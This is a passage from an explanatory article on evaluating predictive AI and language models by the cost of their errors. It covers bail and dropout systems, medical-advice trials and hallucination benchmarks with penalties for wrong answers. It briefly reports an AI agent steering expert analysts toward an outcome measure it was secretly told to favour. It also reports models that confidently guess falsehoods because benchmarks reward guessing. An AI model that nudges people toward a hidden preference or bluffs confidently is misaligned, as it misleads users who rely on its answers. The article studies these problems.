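The newer models almost always did the right analysis when given a plain description of the situation. Without that description, they often recognized the problem but didn't fix it, as happened in 57% of their child-welfare responses and 40% of their health care responses. In many of these responses, they warned that the code didn't estimate risk without intervention. The basic requests never stated which outcome the analyst wanted, so the test partly measures whether a model can guess an unstated goal. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training results were better because researchers who study cause and effect have written so much about that dataset.

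The test has other limits. A language model graded the code, and its grades agreed closely with an author's own, but nobody ran the code. The child-welfare and health care records were synthetic. But analysts may not catch such mistakes. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favor.

Code that passes also depends on assumptions such as ignorability, which the responses seldom mentioned. When the request specified training only on people without the intervention, just 21% of the newer models' passing responses and 2% of the older models' named any assumption behind that method. Passing code also estimates risk without intervention, as Zhang and Coston intended, rather than the effect of intervening. In the stroke example, it would correctly predict 60% for type X and 20% for type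 Y, but a clinic that treated the patients at highest risk would still give the drug to the wrong ones.

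## When people stand between the prediction and the decision

Most of the calculations so far assume that someone acts on every prediction as given, but judges, teachers and doctors usually don't. They have information that the model lacks, and they may ignore or misread its output. A prediction helps them only if it improves their decisions, so its accuracy alone can't show how useful it is to them.

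### What a prediction adds

Let $K$ be what a person already knows about a case, $A$ the model's prediction, and $u(d,Y)$ the utility of decision $d$ when the outcome is $Y$. The most that the prediction can add is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_d \mathbb E[u(d,Y)\mid K,A]\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\max_d \mathbb E[u(d,Y)\mid K]\Big].$$

The first term is the expected utility of someone who makes the best use of the AI's information and their own knowledge, and the second is their expected utility if they make the best use of their own knowledge alone. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity in terms of losses and call it the marginal value of the AI's information. It can't be negative, because someone who uses advice perfectly can always ignore it.

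Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and should treat anyone whose risk of being ill is above 20%. The doctor can see who has a fever. A blood test would also show who has a certain marker.

| | Patients | Ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever and marker | 100 | 70 |
| Fever only | 100 | 10 |
| Marker only | 400 | 10 |
| Neither | 400 | 10 |

Without advice, the doctor treats the 200 patients with a fever, whose average risk is 40%. One model uses only the fever and predicts 40% or 2.5%. Another uses only the marker and predicts 16% or 4%. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

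| | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit of the model alone | Net benefit of the doctor with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever model | 0.83 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Marker model | 0.67 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The doctor's net benefit without advice is also 0.050, so the fever model adds nothing, although it is the more accurate model. The marker model is useless alone, since it never predicts a risk above 20%. But a doctor who combines it with the fever can limit treatment to the 100 patients who have both signs. This misses 10 more ill patients but spares 90 healthy ones. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a model's added value to its value alone can be any number from zero up.

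An evaluator rarely knows what information a doctor had, but can look up the doctor's decisions in records. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures the most a signal could add to the decisions people already make.

The marker model helps the doctor only if the doctor interprets it correctly. It predicts a 16% risk for patients with both signs, whose real risk is 70%. A doctor who took the 16% at face value would treat nobody, and the net benefit would fall from 0.050 to zero. Amin and colleagues call the loss from such mistakes a behavioral penalty. Advice does harm when this penalty is larger than the value the advice adds.

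They focus on one mistake, correlation neglect, in which people treat advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts they have already considered. In the example, a fever raises the risk of illness from 10% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by six. A doctor who notices the fever and then counts the fever model's forecast as separate evidence multiplies the odds by six again, reaching 80%. If the treatment were surgery, worthwhile only above a 50% risk, this doctor would operate on 200 patients who should not have it. In the theory, when the overlap is large, advice never helps people who make this mistake, and they do better without it until the model is good enough to decide alone. The theory assumes that they never learn to use the advice better.

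### Following advice in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) judges how well people rely on a model by comparing them with someone who makes the best choice the available information allows. Researchers often instead call reliance appropriate if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this reliably, because people have to decide before they know whether the model is right.

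Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes/no questions. The model is right on 48 of the 60 routine questions but on 8 of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the model gives 56 right answers, and never following it gives 44. Following it on the routine questions and overruling it on the unusual ones gives 80. The two can therefore gain at most 24 right answers by working together, compared with always following the model.

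Now suppose the person follows the model on 50 of the routine questions and 30 of the unusual ones, and gets 56 right. The whole gain is lost, in two ways:

- The person follows the model 80 times, when 60 would be best. Anyone who follows it that often can get at most 68 right, by choosing all the routine questions first. Guo and colleagues call the missing 12 the reliance loss.
- The person follows it on the wrong questions, which costs the other 12. This is the discrimination loss.

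A general warning about the model's errors might reduce the reliance loss. Reducing the discrimination loss takes information about where the model goes wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied this framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better than the participants that even a perfect user could have gained little by overruling it, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork. In another, Gagan Bansal and others gave participants advice on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They beat both the model and unaided participants, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people trust the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their performance only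 slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The third experiment was about the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. People made better use of the advice when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. The possible gain may be overstated in all three experiments, because when every case is different, a benchmark calculated from the same cases it is tested on partly reflects luck. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to limit this problem.

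### The most accurate teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a person who either accepts a model's answer or solves the case without it. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs $\beta$, and solving a case costs $\lambda$ in effort. If the person solves a share $a$ of cases correctly and the model's stated confidence is $h$, accepting is at least as good when

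$$h-(1-h)\beta\;\ge\;a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h\ge a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a person who never makes mistakes, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the cutoff is 75%. Suppose one model is right 74% of the time and always states 74% confidence. The person never accepts its answers and earns 0.5 per case. A second model is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the other half, and its stated confidence matches those rates. It is less accurate overall, at 70%, but the person can accept its answers on the easier half and earns an average of 0.65.

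Bansal and colleagues trained linear models and small neural networks to minimize log loss, then retrained them to maximize the expected payoff of such a team. On a synthetic dataset built to show the problem, retraining cut the linear model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's realized payoff from 0.59 to 0.65.

On all four real datasets (two on credit, one on repeat offending and one on deaths in hospital), however, retraining lowered the realized payoff with both kinds of model. The training objective calculated the payoff from the probability the model gave to the right answer, and this calculated payoff mostly rose while the realized one fell. On one credit dataset, the linear model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 48% and the team's payoff from 0.575 to 0.500. A person who solves every case alone gets a payoff of exactly 0.500, so the retrained model's confidence was apparently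 too low for anyone to accept its answers.

So the most accurate model may not be the best teammate, but on the real data it was better than the alternative. No people took part. A formula simulated the person working with the model, and it always treated the model's stated confidence as accurate.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to produce risk scores that predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether this advice improved the decisions of a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 cases.

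Their measure counts a decision as wrong if the judge required bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone without bail who then missed court or committed a crime. The records can't show how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But because of randomization, the two groups of cases contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 20 fewer of these people without bail per 1,000 cases in one group, that group must have about 20 more unnecessary bail decisions. The difference in wrong decisions between the groups can therefore be estimated without knowing the total for either group.

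The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of cases without seeing them and 76% with them, but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly. Always following the recommendations would have done no better than the judge did. It would have meant requiring bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the unaided judge, and so would have led to more unnecessary bail.

That comparison depends on weighting the two errors equally. Only 5% of the cases involved a new violent crime, so a rule that released almost everyone would score well on that outcome. A county that considers a violent crime far worse than unnecessary bail could reach a different conclusion, and Ben-Michael and colleagues give a method for testing other weights. The data are also interim and come from one county. The same judge decided cases with and without the advice, and could have applied lessons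 from the first group to the second, which would hide part of any benefit.

The result is not unusual, though. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on algorithms in court and finds that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk score for every middle school student, predicting whether the student would graduate from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated this Dropout Early Warning System with nearly a decade of data. The scores sorted students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group.

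Sorting students accurately by risk doesn't show that the warnings helped anyone. If the warnings had helped, the system would have looked less accurate, as with the heart attack model described earlier. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students just above and just below the cutoffs between risk categories. These students had almost the same scores, so any difference in their graduation rates would come mainly from the label. They estimated that the higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

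That estimate is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none, and it applies only to students near the cutoffs. Perdomo and colleagues cite a year-long randomized trial of similar systems in 73 schools in three other states. The trial found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades.

One possible reason is that the warnings led to little action. About two thirds of schools regularly logged in to see the scores, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state didn't prescribe how they should respond or systematically record what they did. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the help students received didn't work or whether they received any.

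Another reason is that the individual scores added little to what the state already knew. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a school and its district predict dropout almost as well as the full model, which also uses each student's test scores, absences and disciplinary record. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts. The researchers argue that sending help to the worst-affected schools would raise graduation as much as targeting students by score. They assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, which they can't confirm with the Wisconsin data.

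### Medical advice for the public

A language model can assess a medical case well and still fail to help a person assess it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants had to choose the right kind of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly web search and health websites.

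| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the people with models did, but its odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when they read the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something important. Second, many people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people chose among the suggestions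 only slightly better than chance.

Two tests that are easier to run did not predict these failures. In several scenarios, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, but fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

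The trial tested people on written cases, not on illnesses of their own. A patient with a real headache might describe it better than someone working from a script, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions before answering. That would address the first of the two losses, but only another test with people could show whether they then follow the right advice.

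### The same odds in different words

Users influence a model's advice partly through how they word their questions. In one of Bean and colleagues' examples, two people described very similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording in a more controlled way. Its benchmark has 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, such as whether to accept a treatment. Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and each chance is worded three ways, which makes 2,880 prompts. The gain wording might give a 60% chance of success, and the loss wording a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

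Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Switches between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, the answer changed 7% of the time when the wording was repeated and 34% of the time when it was switched.

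A user with fixed costs and benefits has the same best action at a 60% chance of success as at a 40% chance of failure, so the wording shouldn't change the decision. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut such changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out the other probability itself cut them only to 22.8%.

This test is quick and works on any model, but it measures consistency, not quality. Most of the scenarios leave out how much the user would gain or lose, so there is often no correct answer to compare with. A model that answered "no" to everything would get a perfect score. The researchers also didn't test whether people would act differently on a "no" than on an "uncertain."

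### Clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark comes with optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it but doesn't have to act on it.

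*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

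These gains depended partly on how Penda supported clinicians in using the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it, even though Penda judged the alerts to be generally good. The effect grew after Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'.

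But the physicians saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes can make care look better than it is. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from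 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in one group and 401 in the other.

The notes improved again. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. If the trial had measured only the quality of the notes, it would have counted as a clear success.

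Clinicians often didn't follow the advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of them fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Sierra Leone's planners, by contrast, mostly followed their system's advice on medicines.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 21,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, even ignoring the extra uncertainty from randomizing clinicians instead of patients. The tool costs about $0.04 per patient, so even a smaller benefit might justify it.

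Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer said she would have missed an infant's heart murmur without the tool's help. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Missing the defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days, though one case isn't enough to tell how often the tool prevents such misses.

### Slow trials and fast models

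The trials of medical advice took long enough that the models they tested were out of date when the results appeared.

| Study | Models | When people used them | When results appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | Summer 2026 |

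PATH (2025), a global health organization, announced the second Penda trial on March 11, 2025. Enrolling patients took 12 weeks, but the results came more than a year after the announcement. By then OpenAI had released several new models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. The framing benchmark, which needed no patients, could include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some findings should also apply to newer models. Experts found 92% of the red-alert outputs they reviewed acceptable, yet clinicians still ignored most of them in part or entirely. A newer model would presumably write better alerts, but these would do little for clinicians who don't read them. The trial's estimate of the effect on patients is harder to apply to newer models, because a stronger model might catch illnesses that GPT-4o missed.

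Clinics could shorten the delay by building the trial into the rollout, as Penda did in its first study. It randomized access as part of its normal rollout, used records it already collected, and had results about six months after the start. However, the study measured errors in the notes, which is a weaker outcome. Korom and colleagues also ran the tool silently for clinicians in the control group, recording the alerts they would have received. A clinic could run each new model on records of past visits in the same way and see within days how its alerts differ from the previous model's. To learn how clinicians respond, it could keep randomizing access as it replaces one model with the next, and follow patients throughout.

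## Language models graded by the cost of wrong answers

Trials with users are slow, so developers mostly compare language models by giving them a fixed list of questions and scoring the share they get right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, even though the wrong answer is usually more dangerous to someone who acts on it.

Under this scoring, a model should always guess. If its best guess has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a birthday picked at random is right about one time in 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Developers train and select models by their scores on such tests, which favors models that guess when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues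 checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know."

Better training data doesn't remove the need to guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered, but models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

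### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that states a confidence target $t$. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score from answering is then

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above $t$. This is the doctor's cost threshold again, with answering in place of treating and a wrong answer in place of a false alarm. The penalty is the same odds weight that net benefit puts on false alarms.

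Suppose model A gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, while model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 45.

| | Accuracy | Score at $t=0.5$ (penalty 1) | Score at $t=0.75$ (penalty 3) | Score at $t=0.9$ (penalty 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50% | 0 | −100 | −400 |
| Model B | 45% | 35 | 15 | −45 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is more accurate, but B scores higher than A at every target above about 11%. A gives 45 more answers than B, adding 5 right and 40 wrong, so the extra answers help only users who would accept one right answer in nine. Above a target of about 82%, B also makes too many mistakes, so a model that never answers scores higher than either.

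Older tests of hallucination also took points off for errors, but usually without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want it stated, as it is on some human exams. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses when unsure scores best under a light penalty, and one that abstains scores best under a heavy one. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust, so one model could be the best at every penalty level. Graders also don't have to agree on how harmful an error is, because the test measures whether the model can adjust to whatever penalty they set.

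In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They tested four models with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
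| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the safeguard, since it lowers all four models' scores. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raises all four scores. Using the safeguard is still better when the models aren't told about the penalty, so the reversal comes from the penalty itself. Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the safeguard, doing so raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

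### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the best-known test of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, without search, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The index is

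$$100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}},$$

so the penalty is 1 and the implied confidence target is 50%. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. GPT-5's rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrong and its index was about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

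The choice of penalty also affects which model ranks higher. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but it was wrong on 22%, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. With a penalty of 1, Opus is ahead by about 11 points. With a penalty of 3, Haiku would be ahead, with a score of about −50 compared with −58 for Opus. This calculation assumes that neither model would change its behavior if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

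Scores have since risen a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 33. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so current figures aren't comparable with older ones. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, on both measures, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67.

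But the difference between 79 and 67 means that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of those it doesn't get right. With a penalty of 3 it would still score about 43, but with a penalty of 9 it would score about −29. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A model with that rate would score above zero even with a penalty of 9 if it got more than about 27% of questions right. A user who needs 90% confidence might therefore be better off with a model that isn't first on the index or accuracy.

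The hallucination rate alone isn't a good measure of usefulness, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings, not just separate hallucination tests, to penalize wrong answers, and this has begun to happen. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its overall Intelligence Index.

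### Do models respond to penalties?

Stating a penalty helps only if models act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly didn't. They gave ten models, many of them small or inexpensive versions, questions of varying difficulty and stated penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

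Wang and colleagues then decided for the models, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model hadn't used.

All ten models still scored below zero and would have scored higher by never answering. Their stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. A decision rule can't help a model like this much until its confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

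Models responded more in other experiments. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more often as the target rose, but still not often enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a stronger effect by changing the prompt. They asked for a confidence estimate, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know." With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only above 70% confidence. On questions about obscure facts, the share that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to about 36%.

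A model can lower its error rate by abstaining at random more often on hard topics, so Zong and colleagues also made it guess whenever it had abstained. GPT-5 mini had abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and on only 19% of those it would have got right. It therefore chose reasonably well when to abstain, but only about 64% of the answers it gave were right, below the 70% required under the payoffs.

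The reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the three changes to the prompt. It isn't clear why the studies disagree. Wang and colleagues may have seen so little response because they used only penalties, but Kalai and colleagues, who rewarded abstaining in their main experiment, found similar results in a small test with penalties instead. The studies also used different models and questions.

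### Training a model to follow the target

A developer can also train a model on the penalized score. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random target in each training prompt and used the matching penalty as the training reward. The model behaved the same way at every target. Some researchers concluded that the task was too noisy, or that one model couldn't learn so many levels of risk tolerance.

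*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO generates a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division erases the penalty in most groups.

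Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. At a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1. At a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. The adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1, so training discourages the wrong answers no more strongly than at 50%. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

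Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The penalty is then 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raises $b$ from 0 to 1. This reduces the influence of high targets as training goes on. It doesn't change when answering is the better choice, because a question's rewards are all multiplied by the same positive number.

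He and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to answer correctly, so it lost little knowledge.

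At the highest target, 81% is well short of 90%. The results were much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions that the models rarely got right. Even a larger model trained with RLEC had not learned to recognize when it lacked a fact, though it had learned to respond to the target. It missed its targets on these questions by an average of 37 percentage points and would have scored better by abstaining on every one.

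Users may want different targets, so a developer could instead train for all of them at once. Suppose a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target $t$. Twice the average score over all targets is then the model's accuracy minus the Brier score of its stated confidence, by the same calculation that linked the Brier score to average regret. A rival method, RLCR, trains on this reward and uses a separate rule to compare the stated confidence with the user's target. RLCR scored higher with the smaller model and RLEC with the larger one in experiments by He and colleagues.

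### Retrieval systems

Companies often connect a language model to a store of their own documents, which it searches before answering. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three such commercial systems in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They ran 1,000 questions three times and applied the penalties afterwards, without telling the systems about them, so the results reflect how the products normally behave.

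The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. Do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer to these as wrong, even if it was factually correct, because the system must have relied on the model's memory instead of the documents.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 | Score, penalty 9 | Answered when the documents had no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
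| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 98% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 22% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 17% |

Gemini comes first on accuracy, but OpenAI comes first at every penalty shown. The systems were about equally reliable when they answered, at 97% to 98%, and differed mainly in how often they declined.

OpenAI's lead at the lowest penalty depends on the rule about the 18 questions. If factually correct answers to them counted as right, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1, by about 0.938 to 0.929, and OpenAI would still lead at a penalty of 4. Which way of counting is better depends on the use. A correct answer from memory is fine for a trivia question, but the model's memory probably contains nothing relevant to a question about a company's own contract, so an answer the documents don't support is likely to be invented.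 All the authors work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product came last at the main penalty of 4.

### When some errors are worse than others

A single penalty for all wrong answers ignores that some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. If the penalty is 0.1 for the first error and 99 for the second, a model should answer the acronym question when it is at least 9% confident, and the elevator question only when it is at least 99% confident. A confidence target of 75% for both would make it too cautious about acronyms and far too ready to answer about elevators. Users rarely state a target, so the model usually has to judge how serious an error would be.

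Medical researchers have started to build benchmarks that weight errors by harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. It lists 4,249 actions a model might recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated whether each action should be taken and how much harm a mistake would cause. A model loses points for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out necessary ones.

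In the first version, which covered 31 models, safety scores ranged from 46% for o1 mini to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but no significant correlation with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A hospital choosing a model by its medical exam score would therefore have learned little about its safety.

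This doesn't show how much of the difference comes from weighting errors by harm, because NOHARM also uses different questions from MedQA and asks for a plan instead of a choice from a list. Isolating the effect of the weights would require scoring the same answers with and without them.

The results also show that saying nothing can be harmful in medicine. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. OpenAI's o3 mini was the best at avoiding recommendations of doubtful value, but its advice was the least complete and included all the important actions in only 28% of cases. Scoring an abstention as zero would not capture the harm of omissions, because a zero implies that the user is no worse off without an answer.

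A model that offers only reassurance did better than the worst models by number of severe errors, but worse by number of patients at risk of severe harm. It made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, fewer than the 40 made by the worst models. But its errors were spread over about 29 cases, while theirs were concentrated in about 22.

Someone also has to choose the weights. A later version of NOHARM counts a moderate harm as 8 times as bad as a mild one, and a severe harm as 24 times as bad. Wu and colleagues chose these numbers because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. That stability doesn't show that patients would consider one severe harm as bad as three moderate ones.

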